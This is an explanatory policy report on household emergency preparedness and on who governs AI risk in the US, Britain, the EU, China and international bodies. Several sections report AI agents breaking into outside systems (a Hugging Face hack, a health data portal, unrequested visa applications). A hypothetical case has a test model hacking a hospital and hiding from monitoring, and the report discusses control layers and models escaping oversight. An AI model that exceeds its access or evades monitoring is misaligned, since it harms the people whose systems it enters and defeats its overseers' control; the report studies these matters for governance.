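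Stored water matters because it lets people stay in the basement. With three days' supplies, a family in this town could stay there through the period that accounts for more than 80% of the first two weeks' radiation dose.

People who survived the fallout from a full-scale nuclear war could still starve. A 2022 paper by Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food* estimates that such a war might kill five billion people or more, mostly through hunger, because soot in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. A week's food would cover about 1% of the two years the paper considers. After that, households would depend on governments, which might be able to ration grain and change what farmers grow.

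### A pandemic

People who avoid infection in a pandemic also protect others, because they can't pass the disease on. Suppose each case of a new disease infects three more people, and households reduce this to 1.8 by staying at home when ill, airing rooms and wearing masks. One case then leads to about 360 new infections in the tenth round of transmission instead of 59,000, but the outbreak would still grow. To shrink it, people would have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections, which probably requires vaccines, testing or closures that only governments and companies can organise.

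The evidence for simple measures is encouraging but modest. In a large randomised trial in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) found about 11% fewer confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 infections in villages where they had promoted surgical masks. Most people in those villages still did not wear a mask properly, so the benefit of consistent use could be larger.

Stored food would let a family stay indoors during the first days of an outbreak, when least is known about the disease. But a severe engineered pandemic could last for months. Few people could isolate for that long, and those who did would depend on workers who went out to keep the water and electricity running. Good respirators for those workers might save more lives than extra stored food in each home.

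### Losing control of AI

Preparation helps with some of the damage that AI could do. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe, a family would experience a cyberattack on the grid as an ordinary power cut. In the hypothetical nine-day blackout, a household following the Swedish advice would have had enough supplies for seven days, and one following the British advice enough for three. Both would have been better off than a household with no supplies. Backups and prompt security updates also offer some protection against AI-assisted hacking.

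Household supplies would do nothing against a superintelligence that set out to eliminate the people who could switch it off. A week's water is useful if the emergency ends or help comes before it runs out, and in this case neither would happen. The measures against AI risks that Britain announced in October 2026 reflect this. WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, lists stronger cyber defences, a review of legal protections and planning for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, all of which are tasks for the government.

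Kurt Cobb argues in *Why don’t humans respond to extinction-level risks?* (2024) that individual action cannot deal with risks on this scale. His example is a solar storm that disables the whole grid, which would make hardening the wiring in one's own home useless. He is right about prevention, but his example understates the value of preparation. Stored water would still help a homeowner who cannot prevent the outage.

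### Shifting the task onto individuals

Critics of such advice call it "responsibilisation", meaning that a government or company passes its own task to individuals, who then take the blame if things go wrong. The criminologist David Garland used the term in 1996 for policies that made citizens and businesses responsible for preventing crime.

*Protect and Survive*, a British government booklet on nuclear attack, is the classic target for critics of household preparation. Novara Media's *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food* notes that officials prepared it in the 1970s and meant to send it to every home only if war seemed imminent. After press interest, the government put it on sale in 1980. Householders were to build a refuge by leaning doors against an inner wall and piling bags of earth on top, then live on stored food and water for 14 days. The historian E. P. Thompson replied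 with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, arguing that such plans made nuclear war seem survivable and so made it easier for governments to contemplate. Britain had just agreed to host American cruise missiles, which many people thought made the country more of a target.

The physics behind the booklet was reasonable, since earth does block radiation. The stronger complaint is about how the work was divided between the state and households. Switzerland faced the same threat and required proper shelters, while the British government told people to improvise their own from the doors in their homes.

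A company can shift responsibility too. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP popularised the "carbon footprint" with an advertising campaign and an online calculator for personal emissions. The idea grew out of academic work on ecological footprints, and the calculations could be accurate. But the campaign directed attention to consumers' choices while BP kept selling oil and gas, which fits Kemp's complaint that fossil-fuel companies spread the blame.

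The criticism applies more strongly to BP than to the Swedish agency. BP encouraged households to help prevent climate change, though BP had far more power to do so. Sweden maintains an army and a shelter network as well as asking people to store water, and nobody suggests that the water will prevent a war. An AI developer would be more like BP if it urged customers to back up their files while releasing a model it knew to be unsafe.

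Britain's current advice to keep some bottled water at home is sensible, but a minister could not reasonably offer it as an answer to a shortage that better planning would have prevented. The National reports that the country has not built a reservoir since 1992, although hotter summers and planned data centres are increasing demand for water.

### The help that prepared households free up

Officials say that people who look after themselves also help their neighbours. When Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched Prepare, he said that every additional person who prepared would let the government focus more on those who had not (Ward 2024, *Oliver Dowden to tell Brits to stockpile*). The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Basics of home preparedness* tells people who depend on carers that they benefit when others can manage alone.

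In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households that has lost its water supply, emergency crews can deliver to 2,000 households a day. If 4% of households have enough water, as in Britain, the crews need almost five days to reach the other 9,600. If 60% have enough, the crews need two days, and the shorter wait could decide whether a frail person in an unprepared family at the end of the queue survives. Household preparation is therefore partly a public good, so people who can afford it have a moral reason to prepare as well as a selfish one.

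The reply works only if the state reaches the remaining households. About 30% of people in the University of Latvia study said they needed financial help to prepare. Among disabled respondents, 43% could not leave a dangerous place without assistance, a problem that supplies would not solve. A government that relies on the reply owes these people a plan, such as a register of who needs help and enough crews to provide it.

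The government also has to make sure that households hear the advice. Only 23% of Britons remembered seeing any in the previous year. PoliticsHome's *Tories draw up plans for household emergency planning pamphlet* reports that Reed, a Conservative politician, expected the government's campaign to "fall flat" unless every home received a printed guide. The public seems willing to take some responsibility for preparing, but less than it assigns to the government. In the Cabinet Office survey, 82% said the UK government had all or much of the responsibility for getting their area ready for emergencies, and 31% said the same of themselves.

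## Who is responsible for AI risk in the United States

No single government body in the United States is accountable for AI risk. President Trump set up a task force in October 2026 to coordinate work on it, but the task force can't make binding rules. Federal officials can test a frontier model before its release only if the developer agrees. The only American laws written specifically to prevent catastrophes from such models are state laws, above all California's.

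### The White House Accord

During 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their models had entered other organisations' computers. Hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another agent got into a data portal of Australia's public health system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

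1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord has no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

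On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and to propose a definition within 60 days. In federal usage the term therefore covers AI in general, including ordinary chatbots.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They answer to the President and his chief of staff.

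The White House's AI task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), to determine what the federal government's responsibility is. The 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027.

Congress has given the task force no powers, as Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so its leaders can use only the powers of their own offices. The charter leaves industry to manage most of the risk and calls for improvements that agencies could make under existing law, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The White House may extend the task force's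 work or transfer it to a permanent agency.

At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's council of science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The council's appointed members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. Both men signed the Accord, so they have a direct interest in how much control the study recommends.

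The task force and the Accord's signatories met on 3 December and agreed on several dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These dates will make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company has done what it promised, but the government still hasn't stated a penalty for companies that fail to do so.

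### What each body can do

| Body | May | Must | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies, question companies, recommend policy | Report to the President within 120 days | Make rules, or fine or stop a company |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models that developers submit and write voluntary standards | Assess frontier models for national-security risks | Demand a model or block its release |
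| White House science office | Coordinate research policy across agencies | Advise the President on science and technology | Regulate companies |
| Homeland Security | Offer security tools and warnings to companies | Protect civilian federal networks | Make a private developer withdraw a model |
| Pentagon | Choose its AI suppliers and exclude risky ones | Defend military networks and assess models' hacking abilities | Stop civilian sales of a model |
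| FTC | Investigate companies and sue over unfair or deceptive conduct | Enforce consumer-protection law | License models or, in most cases, fine a first offender |
| Congress | Pass laws, fund agencies and summon witnesses | Nothing specific to AI risk | Enforce the laws it passes |
| States | Pass and enforce their own safety laws | Apply the laws they have passed | Contradict a valid federal law |

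The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, comes closest to being a federal inspector of AI models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the department has managed voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Under an executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump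 had cancelled a stricter version the month before because he thought it might hurt American competitiveness.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It defines covered models by their cyber abilities alone, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The government keeps its hacking tests classified. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that it also kept its rules for the voluntary reviews private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents the public from judging whether they are any good.

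The White House science office has a small part in this process, since the order only requires other agencies to consult its director, Michael Kratsios. The Department of Homeland Security has stronger powers over the government's own computers. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must obey. In 2017 the department used such a directive to make them remove software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could also make them remove an AI model, but private customers could keep using the model.

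The Pentagon can hurt a company commercially by designating it a supply-chain risk. It did this to Anthropic in March 2026 to punish the company for refusing to drop its objections to the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, not for making an unsafe model. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the law behind the designation is narrow and cannot restrict customers' work outside their Pentagon contracts. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who called the move a dangerous misuse of a tool meant for technology controlled by adversaries.

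The FTC may be able to enforce the Accord indirectly. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards when none had, the FTC could sue it for deception. A company that openly abandoned the Accord would not be deceiving anyone, so the FTC would have to show that its conduct was unfair, which requires a likely and substantial injury to consumers. So far the agency's best-known AI inquiry concerns chatbots that act as companions to children.

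The Justice Department can prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes. In November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Congress could give any of these bodies stronger powers but has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. The Congress that meets in January, with Democratic majorities in both houses, will decide whether to take up that draft, the Sanders ban or something else.

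### The state laws

California's SB 53, which protects some AI whistleblowers, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. Each must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a safety report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

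All developers of such models must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
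- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each company writes its own safety plan, and the state can act if the company fails to publish the plan, breaks it or lies about it.

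New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar to those of California's law, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's.

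### Whether federal policy can override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against differing state AI laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as creating an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order required the attorney general to form a group to challenge such laws in court. The Justice Department's new task force has taken over that group's work.

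The President cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress could override SB 53, because the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state ones, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, the Justice Department would probably have to argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's animal welfare rules for pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost.

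The administration reasonably complains that state laws are inconsistent, since developers sell the same model in all fifty states. OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", under which Congress would keep many of the states' rules by turning recent and pending state laws into a national standard (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Whether states could still add their own requirements is a harder question. If they couldn't, a weak federal law might leave the public with less protection than Californians have now.

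### The case for self-regulation

The administration's main argument is that AI changes too quickly for legislation. Kupor told Axios that rules based on a fixed state of knowledge would have unintended consequences. This is a good objection to putting technical details in statutes, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may well become outdated. But it is a poor reason to reject a duty to report break-ins or admit inspectors, because neither depends on how a particular model works.

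Officials also fear losing to China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in remarks reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argues that the leading country will be better placed to deal with the dangers. That may be true of dangers from foreign adversaries, but an American company that loses control of its own model is a danger whether or not it is ahead, and hurrying makes losing control more likely. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to discuss AI safety with each other, which would be pointless if neither could exercise any restraint.

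Another reason to rely on the companies is that they employ many of the people who best understand the newest models and can watch them during training. A regulator that knew less might demand useless tests. However, governments regulate aircraft and medicines by making companies supply the evidence and then hiring specialists to check it. The Commerce Department's reviews already work partly this way, but developers can decline to take part.

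Curi reports that Kupor and other officials believe audits and reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional oversight. Directors who conceal a known danger from investors can face lawsuits. But securities law protects investors from being misled, and a company can comply by disclosing a risk and then taking it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This disclosure may protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, but it gives no remedy to anyone else.

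Critics reply that the companies have too little reason to restrain themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, titled a chapter of its report on preparing for AI emergencies "A Public Problem in Private Hands" (CNAS, 2025). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's board committees could help if their members are truly independent, but a firm that delays a model for safety may still lose customers to one that doesn't. A binding rule would put every American developer under the same constraint.

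### When a model breaks into an outside system

Anthropic's disclosures in October show that the government can learn of an incident months after it happens. One of its test models submitted a visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered a group of incidents in late September, told the State Department about the applications on 8 October and contacted the task force the next day. The department said that nobody had processed the applications or hacked its systems.

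The task force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". It named no penalty or means of enforcement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is now building a system for companies to submit their reports.

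A more serious hypothetical case tests the rules better. A large California developer discovers that a model in testing has broken into a hospital chain's computers, copied patients' records and hidden its actions from the company's monitoring software. Nobody has been hurt.

| Who should hear of it | Deadline | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | Doubtful: the White House demands it but has cited no law that requires it |
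| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York's oversight office | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Yes, on broadly similar conditions, if New York's law covers the developer |
| The hospital chain | Immediately | The task force expects it, but neither state's AI law requires it |
| The patients | 60 days after the hospital discovers the breach | Yes, but the duty is the hospital's |

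The duty to report the break-in to California depends on the model's attempt to hide. Without that deception, the break-in would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Patients have a right to know only once the hospital finds out, and the developer may be the only one who can tell the hospital.

The developer's managers could switch the model off within minutes, but no federal official has a clear legal power to make them do so. The task force could put pressure on them, CISA could order civilian agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon could stop buying them, but the test model would keep running. If the developer had not meant the model to break in, prosecutors would struggle to use the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires intent. The President might try to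 use emergency economic powers, but the main statute concerns threats from abroad.

If the managers refused, the FTC, California's attorney general or the hospital chain would have to ask a court for an order stopping the model, and persuade a judge that the company was probably breaking the law. A judge can grant a temporary order within a day in an emergency, but none of the three can ask for one until they know about the break-in.

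## Who is responsible for AI risk in other countries and internationally

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, so most other governments are trying to control products made elsewhere. The European Union and China have each given one body the power to take a model off their market. Britain has a well-funded testing institute but no such power. So far, international bodies can only study and discuss the risks.

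### Who does what in Britain

Kanishka Narayan is the UK minister in charge of AI. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, his speech on 12 October 2026 was his first since the post was raised to Cabinet level. The government disbanded its science and technology department in July, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the government came under pressure to clarify its plans for AI.

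Several ministers now share the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan jointly leads a search for weaknesses in government computer systems with the cyber minister and with Dan Jarvis, the security minister. Jarvis also runs a wider programme against cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that officials are still working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

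Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

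However, the institute cannot block a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that the institute has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. No British regulator can test a model before its release or block one that poses unacceptable risks. If the institute found that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer could still lawfully release it.

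The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on security and helps them during attacks. It received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in its latest year, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre doesn't regulate the companies whose models attackers use.

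### How Britain lost and regained access to American models

The institute normally receives models before their release. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute then disclosed in a letter that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

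Accounts differ on how firm the US government was. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes a request to the companies, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a ban. Anthropic may have treated a request much like a ban, because the Pentagon had already punished it once that year.

Narayan lobbied against the decision, and the White House reversed it in October. He then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed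 about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain's early tests therefore need the consent of the developer and, in practice, the White House. Either can withdraw consent without breaking British law. The institute could still test a model after its release, but a dangerous flaw might already have done harm, and nobody can recall a model whose weights the developer has published. Britain can offer help with testing in return, because its institute has far more money for it than the American one. That probably helped Narayan, but it gives Britain influence only while the US government wants the help.

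A country can host an AI developer's office without controlling the developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could apply directly to some frontier research, but its American parent company could move the most sensitive work abroad.

### What Parliament wants to change

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as hospitals, power and water, and extend them to data centres. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In October the government promised to consider adding measures on AI systems that escape human oversight, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses.

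Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the promise included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident. On 19 October, a week after the promise, the government proposed an amendment. Detailed rules and a consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

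Commentators disagree about how far the amendment reaches. Smith argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. She reasons that a developer could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. The detailed rules may settle the disagreement. Neither commentator describes a power to approve or refuse a model before release.

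If the test model in the invented hospital case had broken into a British hospital, the Bill would require the hospital to report any serious attack it discovered, but on Miller's reading the Californian developer would have no general duty to tell anyone in Britain. Reporting near misses would also remain voluntary. The US government's new guidance has the same weakness because companies may ignore it, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an AI agent escaping control.

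The British government rejected a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones for an emergency AI "kill switch". According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government replied that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair objection to relying on a switch, but a minister might still need one to shut down a British data centre from which an AI agent was attacking hospitals.

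Two parliamentary committees want a separate law on AI. The MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights complain in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. They call for an AI Bill and a single regulator. The Bill would prohibit the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with details to follow a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, is the MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence. But the data protection regulator told the committee that existing legislation could deal with AI's challenges to privacy.

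In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop dangerous development. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, under the committee's proposal ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause risky training or prohibit a release.

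That plan would give Britain one lead agency answerable for the risk. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute also seems sensible, because developers might share less information with scientists who could fine them.

### Whether compulsory tests would cost Britain its access

In early December, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing. Asked whether the law should require this, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it did, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He said that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the developers and no rules.

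Companies sometimes keep models out of particular markets. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, which has no frontier AI law, and 11% in the EU, which has a strict one, compared with the United States. The gap is only four percentage points, but the EU is a much larger market, so developers have more reason to accept its terms than Britain's.

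The dispute in September also weakens Reynolds's case, because Britain lost early access to at least one model while its policy was entirely voluntary. His claim that no single country can remove the danger through legislation is stronger. A British regulator could keep an unsafe model off the British market, but if the model escaped from a laboratory in California, it would endanger people in Britain whether or not they could buy it.

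### The European Union

The EU already has the kind of law that Reynolds fears. Its AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will.

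Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for what counts as "undue delay". Developers that sign it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach (such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer) within five days, and a death within ten. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, but it has the same duties under the Act and must show another way that it fulfils them.

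The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model for testing. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation.

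The duties on new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone most of its separate rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products until August 2028. This delay did not change the duties on frontier developers.

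Even so, developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. They run the required tests themselves, and the AI Office may not see the results until release. The law applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. This gap is serious because many of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing.

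### China

China hosts its own frontier developers, so it can regulate them without another government's consent. The main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies wait for approval before launching a chatbot. The administration can also make a company suspend a service.

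The national standards committee TC260 describes how to carry out the assessment. Its 2024 requirements list 31 risks, many of which concern politics, discrimination or privacy. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

Such pass marks suit a regulator worried about offensive or politically sensitive answers, because each bad answer does limited damage. They are a poor fit for catastrophic risk, because if a model refused 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, an attacker could keep asking until it answered.

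China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI companies and develops technical standards for them, while the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees ethical reviews of sensitive research. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities and research institutes launched in 2025, studies frontier risks and acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it has no power over companies. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 helped produce a second national framework on AI safety. The framework is non-binding guidance that covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons.

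China can therefore stop a public release more easily than the United States or Britain can, but its registration system was designed mainly to control the content chatbots produce for the public. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model without registering it. Separate rules require computer network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within one hour for critical infrastructure. As under the British Bill, the duty falls on the operator, who may not know that an AI agent has broken in.

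### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is similar to the European law but lighter. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can order a company to stop breaking the law, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is so small that it matters to a frontier developer only because of the bad publicity. The ministry also said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

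Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI relies on cooperation and contains no penalties. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies.

### The United Nations and the network of institutes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. The dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy, with its first meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body may consider military AI, inspect companies or make rules.

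The panel could still help hold governments accountable. Climate scientists' agreed reports help courts decide what governments should have known, and no equally authoritative account of AI risk exists. A clear warning from the panel would make it harder for ministers to claim later that they didn't know. However, the panel may have little influence on the US government. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

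National AI safety institutes also work together through a network formed in November 2024 by ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results, which helps them tell whether a model is safer or one institute tested it less thoroughly. China is not a member, and the network has no right to access any model.

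Burnham wants the G20 to go further by signing a "Manchester compact" at its summit in November 2027. Under the compact, developers would tell governments about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and humans would be able to intervene when AI went wrong. IBTimes UK reports that the AI Security Institute will propose technical standards to support these aims. The United States is again the obstacle. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

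### The talks between the United States and China

Trump has been more willing to discuss AI with China. After a summit in September 2026, his administration announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. He and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control.

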